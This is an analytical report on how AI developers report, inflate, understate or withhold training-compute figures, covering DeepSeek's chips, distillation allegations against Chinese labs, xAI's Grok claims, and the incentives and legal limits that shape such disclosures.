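The main dispute is about the compute outside V3's final run. At the end of January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. It put the H800s and H100s at about 10,000 each and thought most of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip that NVIDIA could then sell to China. The estimate is 24 times the size of the cluster that trained V3, but the two figures are consistent because the estimate covers all the chips DeepSeek could use, not just those used for a single run.

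A rough calculation suggests that experiments alone wouldn't explain such a stock. If V3's final run took between a tenth and a quarter of the project's compute, as Denain and Wu found at other companies, the whole project would have taken 11 to 28 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's disclosed cluster of 2,048 chips provides 18 million chip-hours a year, so it could have handled the project in 7 to 19 months. A company with 50,000 chips would presumably use most of them to serve customers, train other models or prepare for larger runs.

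The most serious allegation is that DeepSeek obtained H100s, which NVIDIA was never allowed to sell freely to China. In June 2025 a senior US official, whom Reuters did not name, said that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of them and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. NVIDIA replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official offered no public evidence, and NVIDIA had a commercial interest in showing that the controls didn't need tightening. American lawmakers had also alleged that DeepSeek built its model with restricted chips and stolen US technology.

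Other people in the debate also had reasons to prefer particular numbers. Either a small stock of lawful chips or a large secret one would suggest that the controls are failing, the first because good engineers can manage without the best hardware and the second because smuggling is easy, which is an argument for stricter enforcement. Estimates from people who want a particular policy therefore deserve as much suspicion as DeepSeek's own.

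DeepSeek itself has said little. Before V3, its founder Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. In September 2025, in material published with a paper on R1 in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek therefore had an innocent explanation for the chips, yet it had not mentioned them in its account of V3. The omission fits a company that reports its final runs accurately and leaves the rest unclear, though DeepSeek may have thought the older chips irrelevant.

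### Evidence from the models themselves

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* gave outsiders a way to investigate chips that a developer has not named. Training starts from random values, which software generates from a number called a seed. The way a chip divides this job among its processor cores affects where each value goes, and faint traces of the pattern can survive training. The paper describes a search for those traces in published weights, covering about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout.

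Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips: two versions of DeepSeek's V4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. A search that large should produce one false match of about 8 sigma (standard deviations above random variation), whereas the best evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper chips.

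The evidence is strong on which chips created the initial values but weaker on what happened afterwards. A developer could create the initial values on one machine and train the model on another, although Unemployment Labs considers training on Blackwells the likely explanation. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the same pattern, but Unemployment Labs ruled this out for one DeepSeek model and considers it very unlikely for the other five. It can't tell whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad, or whether anyone broke the law.

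The method can't settle the original argument about V3, because H800s, H100s and H200s leave the same trace. V3's weights are consistent with both DeepSeek's account and the unnamed official's.

Unemployment Labs' best estimates of the size of each run range from 500–600 Blackwells for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3, each for two to three months. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 chips for DeepSeek's V3, which agrees with the 2,048 that the company disclosed. The full range for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 750–6,000. Every best estimate is above the 330 or so B200s that can now trigger a licence requirement for remote access, so all of these companies would have to worry about the new rule if they rented the chips abroad and wanted to keep doing so.

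| Claim about DeepSeek | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final run took 2.788 million H800-hours | DeepSeek | Its own technical report; the arithmetic is consistent |
| It used A100s in preparatory work | DeepSeek | Material published with the R1 paper |
| It had about 50,000 Hopper chips | SemiAnalysis | An outside estimate |
| It obtained large volumes of H100s | A US official | An anonymous statement without public evidence |
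| Blackwells created V4's initial weights | Unemployment Labs | Analysis of public weights |

The Unemployment Labs list records that DeepSeek named H800s for V3 and Moonshot named them for K2 and K2.5, but it shows no developer statement naming the chip for any of the six Blackwell models. Export controls would lead us to expect this pattern, but it isn't conclusive, because the list also shows no statement for the Hopper models from MiniMax and Ant Group, whose chips might have been easier to admit to using.

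### Moonshot, Huawei and the appeal of domestic chips

In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reported that K2 had 32 billion active parameters and had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3×10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3. When the American broadcaster CNBC reported that a later version, K2 Thinking, had cost $4.6 million to train, Moonshot's chief executive said that the number wasn't official and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it went on research and experiments. Critics had made the same objection to DeepSeek's figure, but here the company raised it about a number that flattered it. Moonshot didn't provide a better figure, so the cost stayed unclear.

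Huawei has the opposite motive, because it makes the Ascend chips that compete with NVIDIA's in China. Its 2025 paper on Pangu Ultra reported 135 billion parameters, 13.2 trillion tokens and 8,192 Ascend chips. All the parameters are active, so training compute was about 1.07×10^25 FLOP, more than three times V3's and slightly above the EU threshold. Huawei didn't have to explain where it got the chips, and a large run helped show customers that they worked.

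Developers that buy Chinese chips can share in this advantage by presenting their compute as evidence of national self-sufficiency. They can also name a domestic chip to answer questions about whether they broke US rules. Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. The phrase doesn't name a particular product. Unemployment Labs found no NVIDIA trace in the released weights, which supports the claim but doesn't verify it for every stage of training.

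This motive affects what a company emphasises as well as the total it reports. A company that used domestic chips for one training stage and NVIDIA's for another would benefit from describing the first stage in detail and skipping over the second. Even if its FLOP count were exact, readers could overestimate what China's own hardware can do.

### Does distillation hide compute?

US officials' second explanation for strong Chinese models with low reported compute is that the developers distilled American models, meaning they trained on those models' answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these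 companies' strategy and say that it shortens development and reduces training costs.

The agencies also object that the $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek acquired through distillation, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Casper and colleagues raised a different objection, pointing to the cost of training V3's teacher. DeepSeek openly says that V3 learned reasoning from a model in its own R1 series, but the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used American models as teachers without permission.

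A rough estimate shows how little compute it takes to produce the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its Claude models had answered over 16 million requests from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, sent through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Suppose each exchange produced 1,000 tokens and the teacher had 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the total is:

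2 × (200 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9) ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.2 per cent of V3's training compute, even though the exchanges came from three companies. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $240,000, about 4 per cent of V3's reported cost. Even if the real amounts were several times higher, DeepSeek's total would barely have increased if it had included the compute used to generate such answers.

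The compute used to train the teacher is a much larger omission. If an American model took 10^26 FLOP to train, that is 30 times V3's compute. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count a teacher's training, and attributing all of it to one student would be strange when the same teacher also serves millions of customers. A developer can therefore report a complete FLOP count under the EU's rules even though its model depended on far more compute. The low figure is accurate, but it exaggerates how efficiently the developer could have built the model alone.

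Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The documents show that Chinese researchers distil American models and sometimes say so openly. Small published experiments don't establish how much distillation contributed to the leading commercial models.

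The claim that distillation explains most of China's progress rests on weaker evidence. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Reuters adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

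US officials may ask a Chinese developer whether it smuggled chips if it reports a lot of compute, or whether it copied an American model if it reports little and its own model is good. Reporting no figure gives critics no number to use for either accusation, so the two accusations together favour blurring compute over understating it. DeepSeek published its detailed account of V3 before the copying accusation was widespread, and the account concerned a chip the company could plausibly have bought legally.

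The Chinese government hasn't treated distillation as shameful. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique during talks in Chengdu in July 2026 and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

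## Who gains from a large figure, and who from a small one?

Safety laws and export controls give developers reasons to make their compute look small. Investors and recruits may reward a company for a large figure if they believe it. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains when they should. In his example, an employer can learn something from a candidate's degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as weaker candidates find the degree harder to get.

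The same reasoning applies to a company that displays its compute. Let B be what the company gains if its audience takes it to be strong. The display is informative when:

cost to a strong company < B < cost to a weak company

A cluster of 200,000 chips is credible evidence of a company's strength, because a weak company can't raise the money for it. Any company can make a claim in a blog post for free, and the claim will hurt the company only if someone shows it to be false, so a claim that nobody can check carries little information. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they can seldom check the final training run of a closed model.

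### What each audience can check

Investors can inspect a site and read its contracts before they put money in. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the capital cost of the second data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built around Memphis at $35.8 billion, far more than an unproven company could borrow. Rented capacity is a weaker signal. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, $1.25 billion a month for computing until 2029. But either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

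Recruits can't inspect a cluster before they join, but they soon find out how many chips they can use. A lab that gives them fewer than it promised could lose them and damage its reputation among the researchers it most wants. Customers care less about training compute, because they can test the finished model and compare prices. They do care about the provider's capacity, since a provider that runs short of chips has to ration its service.

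A rival that sees a large figure might give up a race it expects to lose, or respond by buying more chips. Companies watch each other's capacity, which they often express as electric power. In an internal memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts (billion watts) and its own at 1.9, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rivals are hard to fool about a model's training FLOP, because their engineers know roughly how much computation a cluster can do in a given time.

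### xAI's claims about Grok

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has put compute at the centre of its publicity. In September 2024 Musk announced that its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, had come online after 122 days of work. It held 100,000 H100s, and he called it "the most powerful AI training system in the world", as Fortune (2024) reported. That was a claim about capacity.

With Grok 3, xAI began to make claims about training compute, but it kept changing the comparison. Musk wrote that "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2," according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch in February 2025, the company's researchers gave the multiple as 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Two days later, in the official announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025),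 xAI claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" and closed by inviting readers to apply for jobs. xAI gave no total, and it had not disclosed the model's parameter count, training data or methods, as *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes.

Outside estimates roughly support these multiples. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0×10^25 FLOP and Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26, which is 15 times as much. Its Grok 3 estimate is also 12 or 13 times its estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024. However, Epoch AI based both Grok estimates partly on statements by xAI and Musk, so they are not fully independent evidence.

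At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s produce 3.1×10^26 FLOP in 90 days and 4.6×10^26 in about 135 days. Colossus came online 24 weeks (168 days) before the launch, so the hardware could have produced either total.

The claims about Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are harder to reconcile. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. The company said it had used ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Musk said of Grok 4, "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2," as R&D World reported, and claimed a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

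Multiplying the two increases works only if both apply to the whole training run. Suppose Grok 3's pre-training used ten times Grok 2's total compute, and its reinforcement learning used as much as Grok 2's total. If xAI then increased reinforcement learning tenfold without changing pre-training, Grok 4 would have used 20 times Grok 2's compute. Epoch AI, which lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP, 17 times its estimate for Grok 2.

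If Musk's multiple is a count of FLOP, it implies a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, all 200,000 chips at Colossus would need about 440 days to do that much work, or 220 days if they did it all in an 8-bit format. But according to Epoch AI's timeline, the cluster reached that size in February 2025, less than five months before xAI released Grok 4. Musk may have been counting something else. xAI also claimed a sixfold gain in training efficiency, and counting such gains as extra training would give a larger figure than the number of operations the chips performed.

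Some observers have suggested a lower figure, 10^27 FLOP, for xAI's largest run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls this dubious and says other estimates are closer to 10^26. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^27 would occupy the whole of Colossus for 146 days, but only 142 days passed between the cluster reaching full size and the release of Grok 4. The figure is still possible on this hardware, because xAI might have built on compute it had already spent on Grok 3. But such a run would have left few chips for experiments, so Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10^26 is more likely.

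Even that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but describes the xAI statements behind its figures as "often vague". At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours would yield only 3.5×10^26 FLOP.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", in a post that 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reproduces. Epoch AI replied with a satellite image and an estimate that the site could cool only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's profile of the site now puts its computing equipment at 239 megawatts that month, about a quarter of Musk's claim, and at 946 megawatts by mid-June. Adding the 340 megawatts at the first Colossus would have brought the January total to less than 600 megawatts.

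### Meta and OpenAI advertise capacity

Meta used its compute to recruit researchers. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI division as Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. AI News reported that he also said having "basically the most compute per researcher is a strategic advantage", partly because it attracts the best people.

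Compute per researcher is a measure of capacity, and a company can raise it by buying more chips or employing fewer researchers. A lab with half as many chips as its rival but a third as many researchers has more compute per researcher. The measure is sensible for recruits because it is close to the compute each of them will have for experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis found the claim plausible in July 2025, describing Meta as moving from "GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich on a per researcher basis".

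Zuckerberg also wrote, in a memo quoted by AIwire (2025), that Meta's business could support "significantly more compute than smaller labs". In a public post he promised to invest "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). Meta's advertising income makes the promise credible, but that income belongs to shareholders, who may not want it spent this way. A figure that attracts researchers can therefore worry shareholders. Analysts told Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, that investors were still watching the advertising business.

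Meta's total stock of chips also overstates what its AI researchers can use. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. They cover everything OpenAI does on that hardware, including answering ChatGPT users, and do not include a training compute figure for any model.

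| Claim | What it measures | What it reveals about a model's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: Colossus is the most powerful training system | Capacity | A ceiling |
| xAI: Grok 3 used ten times the compute of earlier models | Training compute | A total, if the reader can estimate the earlier models |
| Musk: Grok 4 had 100 times the training of Grok 2 | Unclear | A total that the hardware could not have produced |
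| Musk: Colossus 2 is a gigawatt cluster | Capacity | A ceiling |
| Meta: the most compute per researcher | Capacity divided by staff | Nothing |
| OpenAI: 1.9 gigawatts | Capacity | A ceiling |

### Does capacity impress without giving anything away?

Companies might prefer to boast about capacity because it signals strength without revealing to rivals how much compute a particular model took. For example, a rival could have learned little about GPT-4.5's training compute from OpenAI's capacity. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, which could have performed 1.2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about a nineteenth of that.

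A developer's data-centre capacity doesn't reliably show whether its training compute is rising or falling either. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025, and its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period. But its next flagship model, GPT-5, took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. A rival that had estimated GPT-5's training compute from data-centre power would have guessed too high.

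A company can advertise a cluster that it no longer uses for its own models. Musk called the original Colossus the world's most powerful training system, and Anthropic now rents all of it.

xAI is a poor fit for the hypothesis, because it volunteered multiples for Grok 3 as well as the size of its cluster. Those statements helped Epoch AI make an estimate that it labels "high-precision", while it labels its estimate for GPT-4.5 "low-precision". By boasting about a model, xAI gave outsiders information that OpenAI kept to itself. Meta doesn't fit neatly either, since it had published Llama 3.1's pre-training compute a year before Zuckerberg began talking about compute per researcher.

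Companies may also talk about capacity for a simpler reason. A large data centre is visible to neighbours and utilities and in satellite images, so a company reveals little by announcing one, and it has to describe the project anyway to raise money and get permits. The evidence supports the idea that capacity claims protect information about models, but it doesn't establish that companies make them for that purpose.

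### When a small figure impresses

An efficiency claim relies on the opposite kind of display. The developer presents a low figure as proof that its engineers can do more with less. A simplified formula shows why this can work:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

A model's abilities depend on effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. Before a release, outsiders don't know how able the model will be, so a large training run raises their expectations. After the release they can test the model, and the more compute it took to reach a given level of performance, the less skilled its developer looks. Suppose two models perform equally well, at a level that would take 10^27 FLOP with some standard method. If one developer used 5×10^26 FLOP and the other used 10^26, the first was 2 times as efficient as the standard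 method and the second was 10 times as efficient.

Grok 4 attracted this criticism. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, "They kind of tried to brute force their way to a result." Transformer reports that assessors didn't find the model markedly better than smaller ones. GPT-4.5 had a similar problem. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

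A low figure also appeals to an investor worried about losses, because it suggests that the developer's next model will be cheap to train. But the investor may take it as a sign that the company lacks the chips to compete at a larger scale. A low figure can also make it harder to raise money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and an investor who heard that a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train might reasonably ask what the rest was for. The company would have to explain how much it spends on experiments and on serving customers. NVIDIA's shares fell after DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure spread, which shows how much money investors can lose when nobody explains the difference in time.

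Companies that need a lot of money tend to present efficiency as an addition to scale. When it announced Grok 4, xAI cited both its sixfold efficiency gain and its 200,000 chips. In its *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of its prospectus, SpaceX ties the quality of AI directly to compute, but also tells investors that it trains models at lower cost. The two claims are compatible if each extra chip still improves the result, and together they justify both the spending and the people in charge of it.

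SpaceX deleted a flattering cost figure from a draft of its IPO filing. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, the draft put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure presumably excludes the chips, because Epoch AI's estimate of the full capital cost is about $38 million per megawatt. The public version instead calls construction costs "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". SpaceX's reason isn't known, but a landlord who publishes very low building costs gives its tenants an argument for lower rent.

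Efficiency claims are as easy to make as claims of scale, and often as vague. Inflection, an American start-up, said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's total. Forty per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0×10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that amount for a weaker predecessor. Estimates based on training costs are even less precise. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, or from just above the EU's threshold to California's.

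An efficiency claim is more persuasive when outsiders can examine the model, as they could with DeepSeek's V3. Anthropic claims that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders cannot examine those models to check their size.

### What restrains exaggeration

American securities law forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, whether in a prospectus or a social-media post. In 2018 Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over his posts about taking Tesla private. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle the commission's charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Neither case concerned training compute.

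The law is strictest about a prospectus, because people who buy the shares can sue the company over a material error without proving that it meant to deceive them. So SpaceX's prospectus is more careful than Musk's post of January 2026. It gives a figure of about 1.0 gigawatt for the two Colossus sites combined, not for Colossus 2 alone. SpaceX calculated this by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each can draw, and warns that the result "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". The figure is a fifth higher than the total of Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites that spring, 0.83 gigawatts, whereas Musk's number in January was about four times the outside estimate. SpaceX still calls its cluster "gigawatt-scale", but it defines the term to cover facilities "designed to" handle approximately that much power.

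The same law can encourage companies to be vague. American courts often treat vague superlatives as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, and they give companies more leeway on forecasts than on present facts. A company that published an exact FLOP figure would have neither defence if the figure was wrong.

A company's boast about its compute can also be used against it in a dispute with a regulator. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Grok 3 was the first model Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. When xAI advertised Grok 3's compute, California had no law with a threshold at that level. A developer that advertised a run of the same size today would find it hard to argue that California's SB 53 did not apply.

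Outside inspection can quickly expose false claims about buildings. Epoch AI disputed the gigawatt claim within days, after comparing the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 with what 550,000 chips would need. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because company publications are not enough on their own. Inspectors still have to decide what to count. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, had identified about 59 gas turbines supplying the site, with 1.3 gigawatts of combined capacity. A figure based on the turbines would have exceeded a gigawatt while the chips were still well short of it.

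Satellites can't show what the chips are computing, so inspection can only limit how much training compute a developer could plausibly claim. None of the evidence in these cases proves that a developer inflated a model's training compute. Musk's gigawatt claim was badly wrong when he made it, but it was about capacity rather than a model's training compute. His claim that Grok 4 had 100 times the training of Grok 2 comes closest. It can't be correct as a count of FLOP unless Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is far too high. But Musk didn't define "training", and proving that he inflated the figure would require xAI's own records.

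## Why do developers stay silent, and why does silence not give them away?

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it published the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion) and the training compute (3.14×10^23 FLOP). It released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers exam scores, benchmarks and safety at length but omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI briefly cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

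OpenAI gave the same two reasons, competition and safety, for everything it withheld, so a reader can't tell which one explains the missing compute figure. The safety reason is easier to accept for the architecture and training method, which would help someone build a similar model. A compute total reveals less about how to build one, though publishing it could still affect safety if it provoked competitors into larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing reason. OpenAI also planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

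OpenAI published GPT-4's training compute only in relative terms. Two charts plot the performance of GPT-4 and smaller models against training compute, on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. One shows loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which OpenAI had forecast from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The other shows success on programming problems from a public test, forecast from models trained with at most a thousandth. A single FLOP figure would have let rivals convert the whole axis to FLOP and learn how fast OpenAI's models improved with scale, as well as how much compute GPT-4 took.

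### What a rival learns from a FLOP figure

A rival that knows a model's size can work out how much data the developer used, by turning the usual formula round:

training tokens ≈ training compute / (6 × active parameters)

Suppose a rival believes that a closed model has 200 billion active parameters, perhaps from the speed and price of its answers. If the developer publishes a pre-training figure of 4.8×10^25 FLOP, the rival can calculate that the model was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter. DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. A ratio of 200 would therefore suggest that the developer deliberately trained a smaller model for longer, probably to make it cheaper to run.

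Rivals can also use the figure to judge how efficiently a developer trains its models. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably as developers increase compute, model size and data. A rival can fit this relationship to its own models and estimate how much compute it would need to match the developer's model. If it would need 10^26 FLOP and the developer reports 2×10^25, the difference is worth about $110 million for one training run, at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour for an H100. The rival doesn't learn how to save that money, but it learns that the saving is possible and how much it could afford to spend looking for it.

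Rivals can make a similar comparison with public test scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found that a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. A rival that doesn't know the ratio gets a rougher estimate.

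Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, published such a comparison in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. It tested its own models and several open-weight ones on mathematical reasoning they had not seen in training, scoring them in bits per byte (lower is better). Moonshot's Kimi K2, trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP, scored 0.695. Magic's runs of about 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP scored 0.770 and 0.647, so it needed an amount between those two to match K2. Magic estimates that, on this test, it needs 58 times less compute than K2 and 15 times less than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same score.

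Magic was advertising its own methods, and a company that trains heavily on mathematics would do well on such a test. But any competitor could make the comparison privately. Magic could do it because the developers had released their models' weights and enough detail to calculate the compute. It needed the weights to measure the loss on its own text, so it could not have done the same for a closed model.

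That protection weakened in late 2026, when two leading developers began to publish their models' loss. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's trend as part of a proposal for limits on AI progress. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". Both charts show loss over time, not against compute. If the companies added a FLOP figure for each model, rivals could use the trends to estimate efficiency. The estimates would be imperfect because loss depends on the text used to measure it, but a compute figure now reveals more than it did when loss was also secret.

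### Can rivals already estimate the figure?

A developer loses little by publishing a number its competitors already know. Competitors can often work out the training compute of an open-weight model, because anyone can count its parameters and many developers report the number of training tokens. Rivals also hire each other's engineers, buy chips from the same suppliers and estimate each other's capacity. The secrecy argument is therefore strongest for closed models, though even there rivals probably know more than the public does.

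A more basic flaw in estimating compute from performance is that a rival can only work out how much compute it would need itself to build an equally good model. That matches what the developer used only if the two companies are equally efficient. The rival is trying to learn how efficient the developer is, so it needs evidence about compute that doesn't come from the model's performance.

Information about computing capacity doesn't depend on a model's performance, but it is a poor guide to how much compute went into any one model, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 showed. Even the world's total capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, but only about 12 million if they take two.

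Early attempts to reconstruct GPT-4 show how guesses build on each other. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applies scaling laws to a guessed model size and arrives at about 28 trillion training tokens, 20 times the largest dataset reported at the time (1.4 trillion). Either OpenAI had found that much text or one of the assumptions was wrong, and a compute figure would have helped to determine which.

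Epoch AI's later compute figure for GPT-4 has a 31-fold margin of error, which would carry over to any estimate of the model's efficiency based on it. A published figure with the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission accepts would be far more useful, at least to readers without inside information.

Outsiders can also all make the same mistake. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind his company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. His answer was incomplete, and a commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, was still guessing which Claude models he meant. But McCandlish was describing people in general, and OpenAI or Google may already have had better estimates.

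The objection weakens the secrecy argument but does not defeat it. Publishing a figure gives well-informed rivals a more precise version of what they roughly know, but it gives small companies, critics and regulators new information. A developer concerned only about leading rivals may therefore lose little by disclosing.

### Other reasons to withhold it

Policy analyst David Robusto reviewed seven models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation. He told Tech Brew (*Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*) that there was "a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy", but also that documentation takes time and resources. That effort could explain why a company doesn't update a long document after every release. It doesn't explain well why a company would leave out its training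 compute, a single number it needs for its own planning, unless the company first has to decide what to count.

Copyright is a possible motive for silence because a compute figure helps outsiders estimate how much data a model was trained on. Authors, newspapers and music publishers have sued AI developers over the works they trained on, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by book authors. A developer that had trained on 40 trillion tokens might not want to be asked where it got them. But the number of tokens wouldn't show which works the developer had used, how much of the text was synthetic or how often text was repeated. A court can also order a company to produce its records. Copyright is therefore a good reason to hide a list of sources but a weaker one to hide compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 report does not mention copyright as a reason for withholding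 its data sources or its training compute.

Critics of AI's energy use can also use a FLOP figure to estimate how much electricity a training run consumed. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, implies about 26 million H100-hours at 41 per cent utilisation. At the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, that is 18 gigawatt-hours before counting cooling and other equipment, or roughly what 1,700 American homes use in a year. A developer may want to keep that comparison out of the headlines. Withholding the figure gives limited protection, because the data centre is hard to hide and local disputes usually concern the whole site rather than a single model.

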